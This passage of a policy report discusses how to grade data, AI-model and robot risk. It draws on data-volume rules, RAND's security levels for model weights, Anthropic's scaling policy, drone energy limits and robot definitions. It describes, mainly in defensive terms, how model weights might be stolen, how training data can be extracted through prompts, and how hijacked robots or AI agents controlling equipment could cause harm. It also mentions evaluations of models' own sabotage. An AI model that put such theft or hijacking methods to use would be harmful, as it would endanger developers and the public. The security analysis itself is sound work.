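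Article 32 of the GDPR sets no threshold for the number of people whose data is held, so an organization can't avoid its duty by staying just under one. A hospital with 9,000 patients has nearly the same duty as one with 12,000. But neither hospital can be sure in advance what security an authority will consider appropriate, and a small company may find out only after a breach. The GDPR also requires extra steps for "large scale" processing of special categories of data without defining "large scale".

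### Data that moves and data that stays

Two quantities determine how much a breach exposes. One is the stock, meaning the records a system holds on a given day. The other is the flow, meaning the records that pass through it over a period. Suppose the hospital chatbot talks to 200 new patients a day and deletes each conversation after *T* days. Its stock is then 200 × *T*. An intruder who stays undetected for *d* days can copy that stock on arrival and every new conversation afterwards, so the loss is

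patients exposed = 200 × (*T* + *d*)

The table assumes that the intruder stays for 60 days. Its last column shows what a company would receive in a year if the chatbot sent it a live copy of every conversation.

| Chatbot keeps conversations for | Patients on file | Exposed to the intruder | Received through a live copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73,000 | 85,000 | 73,000 |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 18,000 | 73,000 |
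| 1 day | 200 | 12,200 | 73,000 |

Cutting retention from a year to a month removes most of the data the intruder can steal. Cutting it from a month to a day removes much less, because the loss then depends mainly on how quickly the hospital notices the intruder. Shorter retention at the hospital does not reduce the data exposed through the live copy. A grade based only on stored data would therefore miss a system that forwards all its data and then deletes it. The Justice Department's rule avoids this by adding up transfers over a whole year.

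Other controls act on one quantity more than the other. Processing data on the device reduces the flow, since a robot can recognise a face without sending the picture anywhere, but the face templates then stay on the machine, where a thief can take them. Aggregation reduces both if it goes far enough. Replacing names with codes still leaves one row per person. A daily total of visitors removes those rows, although a total of one can still identify somebody. Deletion reduces the stock only if it reaches backups, copies and anything the system derived from the original.

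A grade that gives credit for such controls has to account for how easily someone could switch them off. A robot that processes video on board may start streaming it after a software update. Grading machines by what they could send would address this, but it would put nearly every device with a camera and a network connection in a high grade. A narrower option is to give credit only for limits that the manufacturer cannot lift remotely, such as a hospital's own firewall that blocks the robot's video traffic.

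### What AI systems hold

Volume rules depend on an organisation knowing whose data it has. It usually knows this for payment records, but not for much of the data in AI systems.

| Data | Why counting people is hard | What reduces the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Users also describe relatives, colleagues and neighbours | Short retention |
| An AI agent's memory | Notes can outlast the conversations they came from | An expiry date on each note |
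| Fine-tuning data, used to adapt a model to a task | Each training run may leave another copy | Filtering before training, deleting copies afterwards |
| Facts memorised by a model | Nobody has a list of them | Keeping sensitive records out of training |
| Robots' video and audio | Passers-by never signed up | Processing on the robot |
| Robots' maps | A floor plan may concern no particular person | Storing the map only on site |
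| Robots' face and voice templates | One household's robot holds only a few | Enrolling only people who agree |

The conversation logs of a chatbot with 9,000 users may contain health information on 15,000 people, because users also ask about a mother's dementia or a child's rash. The Justice Department's thresholds are based on the number of people the data concern, so a company that counts only its accounts could exceed a threshold without noticing.

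Because a model can memorise facts, access to it may amount to access to its training data. One of the rule's examples covers this case. A US subsidiary trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk sensitive data and sells access worldwide, including to its parent company in a country of concern. Selling that access to the parent is a prohibited transaction if the subsidiary knows or should know that prompts can bring out the training data. The example does not specify how many people's records a user must be able to extract. A developer could estimate how many can be extracted by running extraction tests, though a failed test is weak evidence that nobody else will succeed.

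Legal definitions of biometric data can leave out robots' recordings. Under the rule's text, reproduced in ReadRegs' *Title 28 · DOJ*, biometric identifiers include faces, voice prints and gait, but only when someone has enrolled them in a biometric system. A delivery robot that films 5,000 pedestrians has therefore collected no biometric identifiers, while a home robot that learns a family's faces has. Article 9 of the GDPR similarly covers biometric data only when it is used for identification. But whoever receives the raw video can run face recognition on it later. A grade for robots would be better if it counted recordings from which a recipient could make biometric templates, at least when the robot sends them off the premises.

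Training data for robots may come under separate rules. The International Organization for Standardization is reviewing a draft, *Humanoid robot datasets*, whose security and privacy requirements cover datasets from planning to decommissioning. It would apply to anyone who creates or manages such datasets, including individuals.

### What robots have sent and exposed

In 2025 the robot-security company Alias Robotics examined the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Its researchers analysed the robot's software, observed it in operation, and partly broke the encryption that protected its configuration. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a review of such work by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the G1 sent data about its sensors and internal services to outside servers every 300 seconds, or 288 times a day, without the operator's knowledge.

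The evidence is stronger on how often the robot sent data than on what it sent. Recorded Future's text describes the data as "potentially including audio, video, and spatial mapping", but one of its figure captions presents the transmission of audio and video as a finding. Readings of battery charge and joint positions every five minutes would reveal when a factory runs its shifts, while a live video stream would reveal what it makes. These two kinds of data deserve different grades, and the transmission interval doesn't show which kind was sent.

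Also in 2025, researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's four-legged Go1 robot. Recorded Future, citing Axios, reports that an exposed web interface could let attackers locate the robots around the world and watch the live camera feed of any that were online, without logging in. If owners had kept the default password, attackers could also take full control.

Household machines have had similar failures. In February 2026 The Verge reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. The credentials for his machine also gave him access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live camera feeds and floor plans. Recorded Future mentions an earlier case in which a hacker used Ecovacs vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs at people in their homes.

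Encrypting data in transit would not have prevented these exposures. The G1 sent its data to the outside servers by design, and the Go1's interface and DJI's servers gave camera feeds to unauthorised people. The cases therefore suggest a need for controls on what a robot may send and who may request it. These cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are. Researchers also choose which machines to examine and seldom publicise the secure ones.

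Recorded Future also describes a hypothetical munitions factory that buys 100 humanoid robots from an overseas vendor at about half the price of an American model. From the moment they start, the robots send camera, microphone, location and mapping data to the country of manufacture, revealing the factory's layout, processes and chemical stocks. If that country were China, the Justice Department's thresholds might not cover any of this data. The 100 robots are a tenth of the threshold for location data, and enrolling the faces of 900 workers would still fall below the threshold for biometrics. The floor plan and chemical inventory are not personal data, so the thresholds don't apply to them. The factory would fall under the rule only if some of the data qualified as government-related. Its other obligations, such as the defence contractor rules, depend on the data's sensitivity rather than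 its volume.

### China's planned standard for humanoid robots

China may become the first large producer to write data rules specifically for humanoid robots, but it has not yet drafted them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice issued on December 2, 2026, invites comments from December 3 to 9 on a plan to create nine mandatory national standards, including one on electrical safety and one on ethical design, which would contain the data rules. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting should take 18 months, which would put the finished text in mid-2028 at the earliest. Unitree is among the manufacturers helping to write it.

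According to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, the standard would require:

- informed consent to data collection
- automatic protection in private settings
- encrypted storage of biometric features
- deletion of data within a time limit
- irreversible destruction of a robot's data when its owner scraps it

Xinhua's report doesn't give the time limit. ABC Color instead describes deletion at the user's request, which is a weaker protection because most people never ask. The rules could include both, but only the draft will show whether they do. The package also includes a separate standard on protecting sensitive data.

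These rules deal more with the data a robot stores than with the data it sends. Wiping a scrapped robot keeps a second-hand buyer from finding the previous family's faces and floor plan. If the robot encrypts its stored data, it can make that data unreadable by destroying the key. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) describes the final wipe as covering the data on the robot, so the time limit and consent rules would have to cover any copies on the manufacturer's servers. The plan would also give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would help investigators trace a machine after an accident but make every transmission easier to link to one household.

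The reported rules contain no volume thresholds. They would cover a single robot in a pensioner's flat, which would fall below any bulk-data threshold, but would set the same requirements for a manufacturer with a hundred thousand robots connected to one server. Servers on that scale are likely, since Global Times cites a ministry official's forecast that China will produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. A baseline for every robot and a stricter grade for the servers they connect to would cover both cases.

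### Splitting the data to stay below a threshold

A company could try to stay under a numeric threshold by dividing its data, but the Justice Department's rule blocks the simplest methods. In CustomsMobile's copy of the definition, all deals between the same American party and the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months are added together, so selling a buyer 90 genomes in June and another 90 in July counts as selling 180. China's March 2024 rules on exporting personal data instead restart the count each January 1, so a company can stay under a threshold by splitting a large transfer across New Year.

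Splitting transfers among several parties is harder to stop. If two American clinics each give the same Chinese laboratory 90 genomes, the laboratory has 180, but neither clinic-laboratory pair has passed the threshold of 100. The rule separately forbids deals designed to evade it, but a prosecutor would have to prove that purpose, and the clinics may not know about each other.

Home robots divide the data this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a manufacturer in a country of concern sells 50,000 robots to American households, and each robot enrols three faces. The manufacturer's server then holds 150,000 face templates, which is 150 times the threshold of 1,000 for biometrics. But each household is a separate American party that sends only three, far below the threshold. The total would count if a single American distributor handled the data for all the robots. Otherwise the rule counts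 each household's transfer separately, even though the danger comes from the combined collection on the server.

Numeric thresholds are also partly arbitrary, since a dataset of 10,001 patients poses almost the same risk as one of 10,000. Even careful readers can disagree about where a threshold lies. The rule's threshold for genomic data is more than 100 people, but WashU's guidance gives it as 100 or more, so the two texts treat a study with exactly 100 participants differently. Privacy World remarks that 1,000 people is a low number for "bulk" data, and that the thresholds may not help companies in data-intensive industries such as advertising technology.

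The size of the jump in requirements at the threshold is a bigger problem than the exact number where it is set. In Gordon and Loeb's model, the right amount of protection rises gradually with the possible loss, but the Justice Department's rule goes from no requirements to all of them at the threshold. A hospital slightly above it may find it cheaper to drop a few hundred patients from a dataset than to secure the data. The dropped patients benefit, but the thousands who remain get no protection from the rule.

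Setting several thresholds would make the jump in requirements at each one smaller, so companies would gain less by staying just below it. For ordinary personal data, China's export rules require a standard contract or certification once the data covers 100,000 people, and a government security assessment above 1 million. For sensitive data, the assessment starts at 10,000 people. Extra thresholds don't help if the regulator counts the wrong collection of data. For home robots, the regulator could require manufacturers, as a condition of sale, to report how many people's data the whole fleet has sent, and set the grade of the central servers by that total.

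## Security levels for AI model weights

The most valuable file that many AI developers own holds a model's learned weights. Anyone who copies this file has the model, even if the file contains no personal data, so the number of people in a dataset does not measure the file's value.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why the file containing a model's weights can hold most of a developer's investment. Training a model from scratch takes computing power, data and methods that the developer has worked out. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and a computer to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost less than half a cent per thousand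 tokens (word fragments).

The file also contains the model's dangerous capabilities. When people use a model through its developer's website, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

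The harm from a theft of model weights rises with the model's abilities. A leak of a model that writes mediocre essays costs its owner some money, but a leak of one that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen may lead to strangers' deaths, even though the file may be no larger. A developer has to test what a model can do before it knows how much protection the weights need. It also bears only part of the loss from a theft, so it has a reason to spend too little on security, as does a hospital that weighs only its own costs.

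### Levels defined by the attacker

Unlike NIST, RAND bases its security levels on attacker tiers, as do some standards for industrial control systems. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five tiers of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method generally belongs in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest tiers but higher for the strongest attackers, so a company that thinks only about ordinary criminals could overlook them.

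| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Protection of data and networks, for example | Protection of sites and staff, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Second proof of identity at login, access logs | A cloud provider's data centre, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system | Guards, visitor logs, security drills |
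| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets researchers use the weights but hinders copying | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Weights encrypted even during use, hardware limits on output | No devices near the weights, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | Supervised access for everyone, protection for executives |

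Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND also asks for independent layers of security, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. SL3 needs two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, an attack would get through two layers once in 100 attempts, four layers once in 10,000 and eight layers once in 100 million. Real layers often share administrators, suppliers or software, so attacks would succeed more often than this.

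A system that meets its security level will not stop every attack. RAND defines SL4 as likely to thwart "most" standard operations by leading state agencies, and RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation. If a defence stops 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND's upper levels incorporate government rules for sensitive data. SL3 includes the 110 requirements behind CMMC Level 2 and, as a future step, those of CMMC Level 3. SL4 calls for the strictest grade in FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of Top Secret intelligence. A regulator could therefore place weights and government documents on roughly the same scale.

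### Protecting the file in storage and in use

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk with ordinary tools, and SL2 adds encryption whenever the weights move between machines. But a computer running the model normally has to decrypt the weights in its memory to answer a question, and someone who controls that computer could copy them. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

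SL3 reduces this risk by limiting who can reach the file and how. Researchers send their work to a program that runs the model and returns results without giving them the weights, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Attackers can also try to imitate a model by collecting its answers through the public service, so SL3 limits how many requests one set of credentials can make.

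At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software alone at critical points. It uses confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

SL4 also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the system, which makes frontier models slow to steal because they are so large. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy through a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the hardware allows only one megabyte per second, the copy takes almost twelve days, but that rate still allows more than 100,000 words of text every second. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this control. Some thought it would stop theft with little effect on legitimate use, while others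 thought it would be ineffective and seriously disruptive.

SL5 requires an isolated network, which conflicts with selling a model over the internet. RAND makes an exception for production use and calls for new hardware that could run a model for customers without exposing its weights. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

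Spending on one kind of protection does not make up for neglecting another. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and the use of a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server can bypass every control around the main copy.

RAND's levels cover only the theft or imitation of weights, so they address confidentiality but not integrity or availability. This is a serious omission for embodied AI, where security levels also need to include controls against tampering with the model.

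### How Anthropic ties security to capability

RAND does not decide which models need which level. Anthropic has tried to do so since 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL numbers don't correspond to RAND's, so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main concern was that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The rule then in force required Anthropic to apply a higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below. Uncertain cases therefore got the higher standard, whereas FIPS 199 contains no instruction to rate doubtful cases higher.

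In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. Nobody would have permanent high-privilege access to the weights. Employees would get temporary access only after giving a reason, using a hardware security device and getting a colleague's approval. Staff would run only approved software on their machines, and fake weight files would help expose intruders. Physical measures would include sweeps for listening devices and staged break-ins. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the final controls also limited outbound network traffic, which slows the copying of a large file.

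Eight days before it activated the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that, in the weapons scenario, the company worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing a public model's safeguards than by stealing the weights. That is plausible for terrorists, who could reach a public chatbot more easily than an engineer. It is less convincing for a foreign government that wants the weights for its own AI programme, and RAND's SL3 does cover insiders.

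### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protection in place. The rewritten policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that general commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise a careful developer might fall behind while the least careful ones set the pace.

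The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table gives the policy's security parts as of July 2026.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protection or improve on it | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
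| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research projects on extreme security, central logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND's SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, the company says it may pause but does not have to. A law that bound all developers would remove much of the reason for making the promise conditional.

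Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need. A developer should instead make a "strong argument" that a given kind of attacker will not cause catastrophic harm. This approach suits a field where methods change quickly, but outsiders can check a list of controls more easily than an argument.

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within a few months. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, when the weights already exist. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, draws on RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each of its capability thresholds, with the most protection for models that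 could automate AI research. Both companies may have changed these terms since.

### How close developers are to the upper levels

AI companies do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, personally estimates that most leading developers have nearly finished SL2 and are moving into SL3, and that the most advanced may have started on SL4.

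Anthropic publicly aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to this goal, because it is building more of its own. On the same page, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the capability for which it recommends roughly SL4 could arrive months before the deadline for these more general improvements.

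Anthropic has also tested how much productivity it would lose under extreme security. According to its *Previous goals*, an archive of completed projects, the company built prototype environments that imitate isolated networks and ran its normal work in them. It set aside the matching physical controls in favour of other work. In May 2026 its staff doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October they planned to deploy some systems for running models in isolated environments soon, but gave no date.

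A second project deals with tampering, which RAND's levels leave out. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. If an intruder swapped or altered the model, the check should fail. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to the text its models exchange internally, which caught one harmless error. A similar check could help the owner of a robot fleet detect an altered model.

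### The cost of slower research

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some believed SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most disputed measures were those that would slow research or make collaboration harder. For example, some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

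RAND proposes giving researchers better tools, so that many people can use a model while very few can read its weights. That may preserve much of the convenience at SL3, but it helps less at SL5, where a company must accept longer outages because staff may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. Anthropic has not published the productivity loss it measured, and without such figures a regulator can't tell how much of the resistance is due to real losses.

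RAND warns that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place. A developer that waits for a dangerous model before it redesigns its data centres will have to either hold the model back or leave it underprotected. RAND therefore recommends that companies that must climb several levels quickly start early on the slowest measures, even before they finish the lower levels.

### Models whose weights are public

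RAND excludes models that their developers have already published, since protecting one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of efforts to prevent model theft, most of the known frontier models from China have openly published weights.

Public models also reduce the value of protecting secret ones. If a public model can do almost everything a secret one can, a thief gains little by stealing the secret one, and its developer could reasonably lower its security grade. But if the secret model can help design a weapon and no public model can, theft would make a new ability available outside the developer. The grade should therefore depend partly on how far the model is ahead of public ones, and developers should review it as public models improve.

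RAND recommends weighing the risks before publishing a model, because nobody can reverse the decision. A hospital or factory that runs a published model must still keep intruders from replacing its copy with an altered one.

### Companies that grade themselves

A developer usually decides for itself how capable its model is, which threshold applies and whether its protection is good enough. It can also redefine the threshold. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news article about a later Anthropic risk report, the company thinks its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold.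 Under the old wording, the same judgment could have put the models in the category for which Anthropic recommends roughly SL4.

Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat it is concerned about. That may be right, since "significantly help" is vague enough that it could describe a good textbook. The company also records such changes publicly, shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lets staff report violations anonymously. These measures make it harder to lower a grade quietly, but Anthropic still makes the decision and has to pay for any higher grade.

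Outside checks are limited so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, but that report assessed harm from the model's own actions, such as sabotage. An outside firm is also to review each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were adequate.

The policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but The Next Web reports that it has not done so. A regulator that adopted RAND's levels would need an independent assessor and would have to prevent developers from rewriting a threshold just as a model approaches it.

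## Measuring the physical power of a machine that acts

To grade machines by physical capacity, a regulator needs something to measure, just as the Justice Department counts the people in a dataset. Kinetic energy, the energy of a moving object, is the obvious candidate, because an inspector can calculate it from two figures on a data sheet:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

With mass in kilograms and speed in metres per second, the result is in joules (J). One joule lifts an apple about a metre.

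| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J |
| Small humanoid robot | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 70 J |
| Large four-legged robot | 60 kg | 6 m/s | about 1,100 J |
| Car in town | 1,800 kg | 15 m/s | about 200,000 J |
| Loaded truck on a motorway | 36,000 kg | 25 m/s | about 11 million J |

The truck has about 160,000 times the energy of the humanoid. With differences this large, grades set a factor of ten apart would separate the machines even if the estimates were poor.

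Kinetic energy is proportional to mass and to the square of speed. A car at 30 m/s has four times the energy it has at 15 m/s, so a regulator has to decide which speed to use. Normal operating speed may be reasonable for accidents. For attacks, the highest speed the motors can reach is a better choice, because an intruder who controls the software can remove any speed limit it sets.

The formula also leaves out the energy a machine releases when it falls. If the humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops 60 cm, it releases about 200 J, nearly three times its walking energy.

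### Impact limits for drones

A 2019 European Union regulation on drone products sorts small drones into classes mainly by mass. Class C0 covers drones under 250 grams. A drone qualifies for C1 if it weighs less than 900 grams or would transmit less than 80 J to a person's head when it hits at terminal velocity, the steady speed it reaches in a long fall. C2 covers drones under 4 kg, and C3 and C4 cover those under 25 kg. Pilots must generally keep the heavier classes farther from people.

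The mass and energy tests for C1 don't match exactly. A 900-gram drone at the class's top speed of 19 m/s has about 160 J of kinetic energy, twice the energy limit. Only part of that would reach the head, though, because a drone bends, breaks or glances off.

The regulation also requires C2 drones to have a command link protected against unauthorised access, unless they fly on a tether. It sets no such requirement for C0 and C1, which fits Gordon and Loeb's result for small losses. The requirement is graded by physical capacity but ignores the drone's camera. An intruder who takes over a 200-gram drone can't do much damage by crashing it but can still film through a bedroom window.

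American rules for flying drones over people use lower figures than the EU's 80 J. A Category 2 drone may not injure someone as severely as a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) would. Category 3 drones, for which the figure is 25 foot-pounds (34 J), may not fly over open-air crowds. Because the American limits are based on the severity of the injury rather than the energy that reaches the head, as in the EU, a soft drone could transfer more than 15 J and still meet the Category 2 limit. The American categories don't require a protected command link.

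### Weight and fleet size in the proposed US drone rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight under a new rule, Part 108, which it proposed jointly with the Transportation Security Administration in August 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). The final rule was due by December 7, 2026, and was still under review as that date approached (AVweb, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). It will probably resemble the proposal, since a senior transport official said in July that the public version was "very much what's coming" (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, 2026).

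The proposal uses both the weight of each drone and the number an operator flies. An operator within the limits below could work under a permit, the simpler form of approval.

| Use | Most active drones | Heaviest drone, loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds (25 kg) |
| Farming | 25 | 1,320 pounds (600 kg) |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 pounds (50 kg) |
| Public services such as firefighting | 25 | 110 pounds (50 kg) |

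An operator that wanted to exceed these limits would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a formal system for managing safety.

The farming limits allow more energy than the delivery limits. At 25 m/s, 100 delivery drones of the maximum weight would together have about 0.8 million J of kinetic energy, and 25 of the heaviest farm drones would have about 4.7 million J. The difference makes sense because farm drones fly over crops, while delivery drones fly over streets. The proposal also sorts the ground below into categories by population density, so it accounts for the people who might be hit as well as the energy of the impact.

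The limit on fleet size also limits the harm from a compromise of the operator's control system that affects all of its aircraft at once. The proposal would require cybersecurity policies from both permit and certificate holders, so weight and fleet size would mostly determine how closely the FAA supervises an operator.

### Contact limits for robots that work beside people

Collaborative robots are factory arms that share a workspace with people without a fence around them. A 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/TS 15066, limits how hard these arms may press or strike a person. The limits, which differ by body part, moved into the organization's main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. A robot may press on the chest with at most 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14 kg object, or strike it briefly with up to twice that force. The limits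 are set roughly where contact starts to hurt, well below the force that breaks bones.

The specification converts force into speed by treating the body as a spring. In its model, a person's chest has a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The robot's moving mass and the person's mass combine into a single figure, μ, equal to their product divided by their sum. The highest permitted speed is then

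speed = force limit / √(μ*k*)

For an arm with 10 kg of moving mass, μ is 8 kg and the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.63 m/s. For the 35 kg humanoid, it gives about 0.4 m/s if the robot's whole mass contributes to the impact. At its walking speed of 2 m/s, the humanoid has 70 J of kinetic energy, far less than a moving car, but the same model predicts an impact force of nearly 1,400 newtons, about five times the limit for contact with a factory worker.

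Contact limits protect workers only while the robot's controller enforces them. If the motors could move the arm at 2 m/s, an intruder who removed the speed limit could make it hit with a force of about 900 newtons, unless gears or another mechanical part kept the arm slower.

### What energy leaves out

A robot can cause a disaster with very little energy of its own. Opening a quarter-turn valve that needs 20 newton-metres of torque takes about 31 J, less than half the energy of the walking humanoid. If the valve holds back chlorine, the escaping gas does the harm. Unlocking a door for a burglar or carrying a weapon to someone who will use it takes even less energy. In each case, the danger depends on what the robot can reach and handle.

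Energy is also a poor guide to the danger of a fleet. 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper, reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. If each weighed 35 kg and walked at 2 m/s, their combined kinetic energy would be 2.8 million J, a quarter of that of one loaded truck. But 40,000 hijacked humanoids could enter thousands of buildings at once, while a truck can hit only what is near a road.

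An AI agent that runs only on a server has no kinetic energy, but it has the physical power of whatever it can switch on or off. Home power inverters, which convert current from solar panels for household use, are one example. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, added foreign-made inverters to its list of security risks. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that foreign firms could turn them off remotely. Switching off 100,000 inverters of 10 kilowatts each on a sunny day would remove a gigawatt from the grid, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An AI agent with permission to manage those inverters could do the same by mistake or under an attacker's control.

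A regulator should therefore grade such an agent by the equipment it has permission to control. If the hospital gave its chatbot control of the pumps that deliver drugs to patients, the chatbot would quickly move from the bottom of the physical scale to near the top, although its code and data stayed the same. Removing the permission would lower the grade again.

### Broader measures

Several other properties could supplement energy, and each has gaps of its own.

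| Measure | How an inspector could test it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Top speed, range, height of obstacle it can climb | What the machine can do when it arrives |
| Dexterity | Success at set tasks, such as turning a key or a valve | Strength and speed |
| Payload | Heaviest load it can carry | Small loads that are dangerous |
| On-board computing | How long it can keep working without a network | Robots that a distant server controls |
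| Reach | Places and equipment it can get to, including through a network | Changes after installation |
| Number of units | Machines that one server or update can command | Differences between the machines |

Dexterity is probably the hardest property to reduce to a number. A hand's joints are easy to count, but the count can mislead, because a hand with many joints and poor control may be unable to turn a key, while a simple gripper can pull a lever. Tests of specific tasks would measure dexterity more directly, but they would go out of date faster than a measurement of weight, because a software update can enable the same hand to do a new task.

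A robot that does all its processing on board can keep its video private, but its owner can't stop it by cutting the network connection. A robot that depends on a server stops when the connection fails, but whoever controls the server controls every robot connected to it.

The measures also interact. For example, a dexterous hand is more dangerous on a robot that can climb stairs, and RAND has proposed looking for risky combinations of capabilities. Two governments had to choose among such measures in 2026, when each wrote a legal definition of the robots it considered a concern.

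### The American definition

The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the approval that most electronic devices need before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices". Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026), a law-firm summary, gives the definition. An advanced robotic device:

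- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground
- operates at a distance from a human, by following commands or responding to its sensors
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation

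The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, so a robot with little computing power of its own can still count. Because a device must meet all four criteria, a manufacturer could escape the definition by making the robot lighter or its connection slower.

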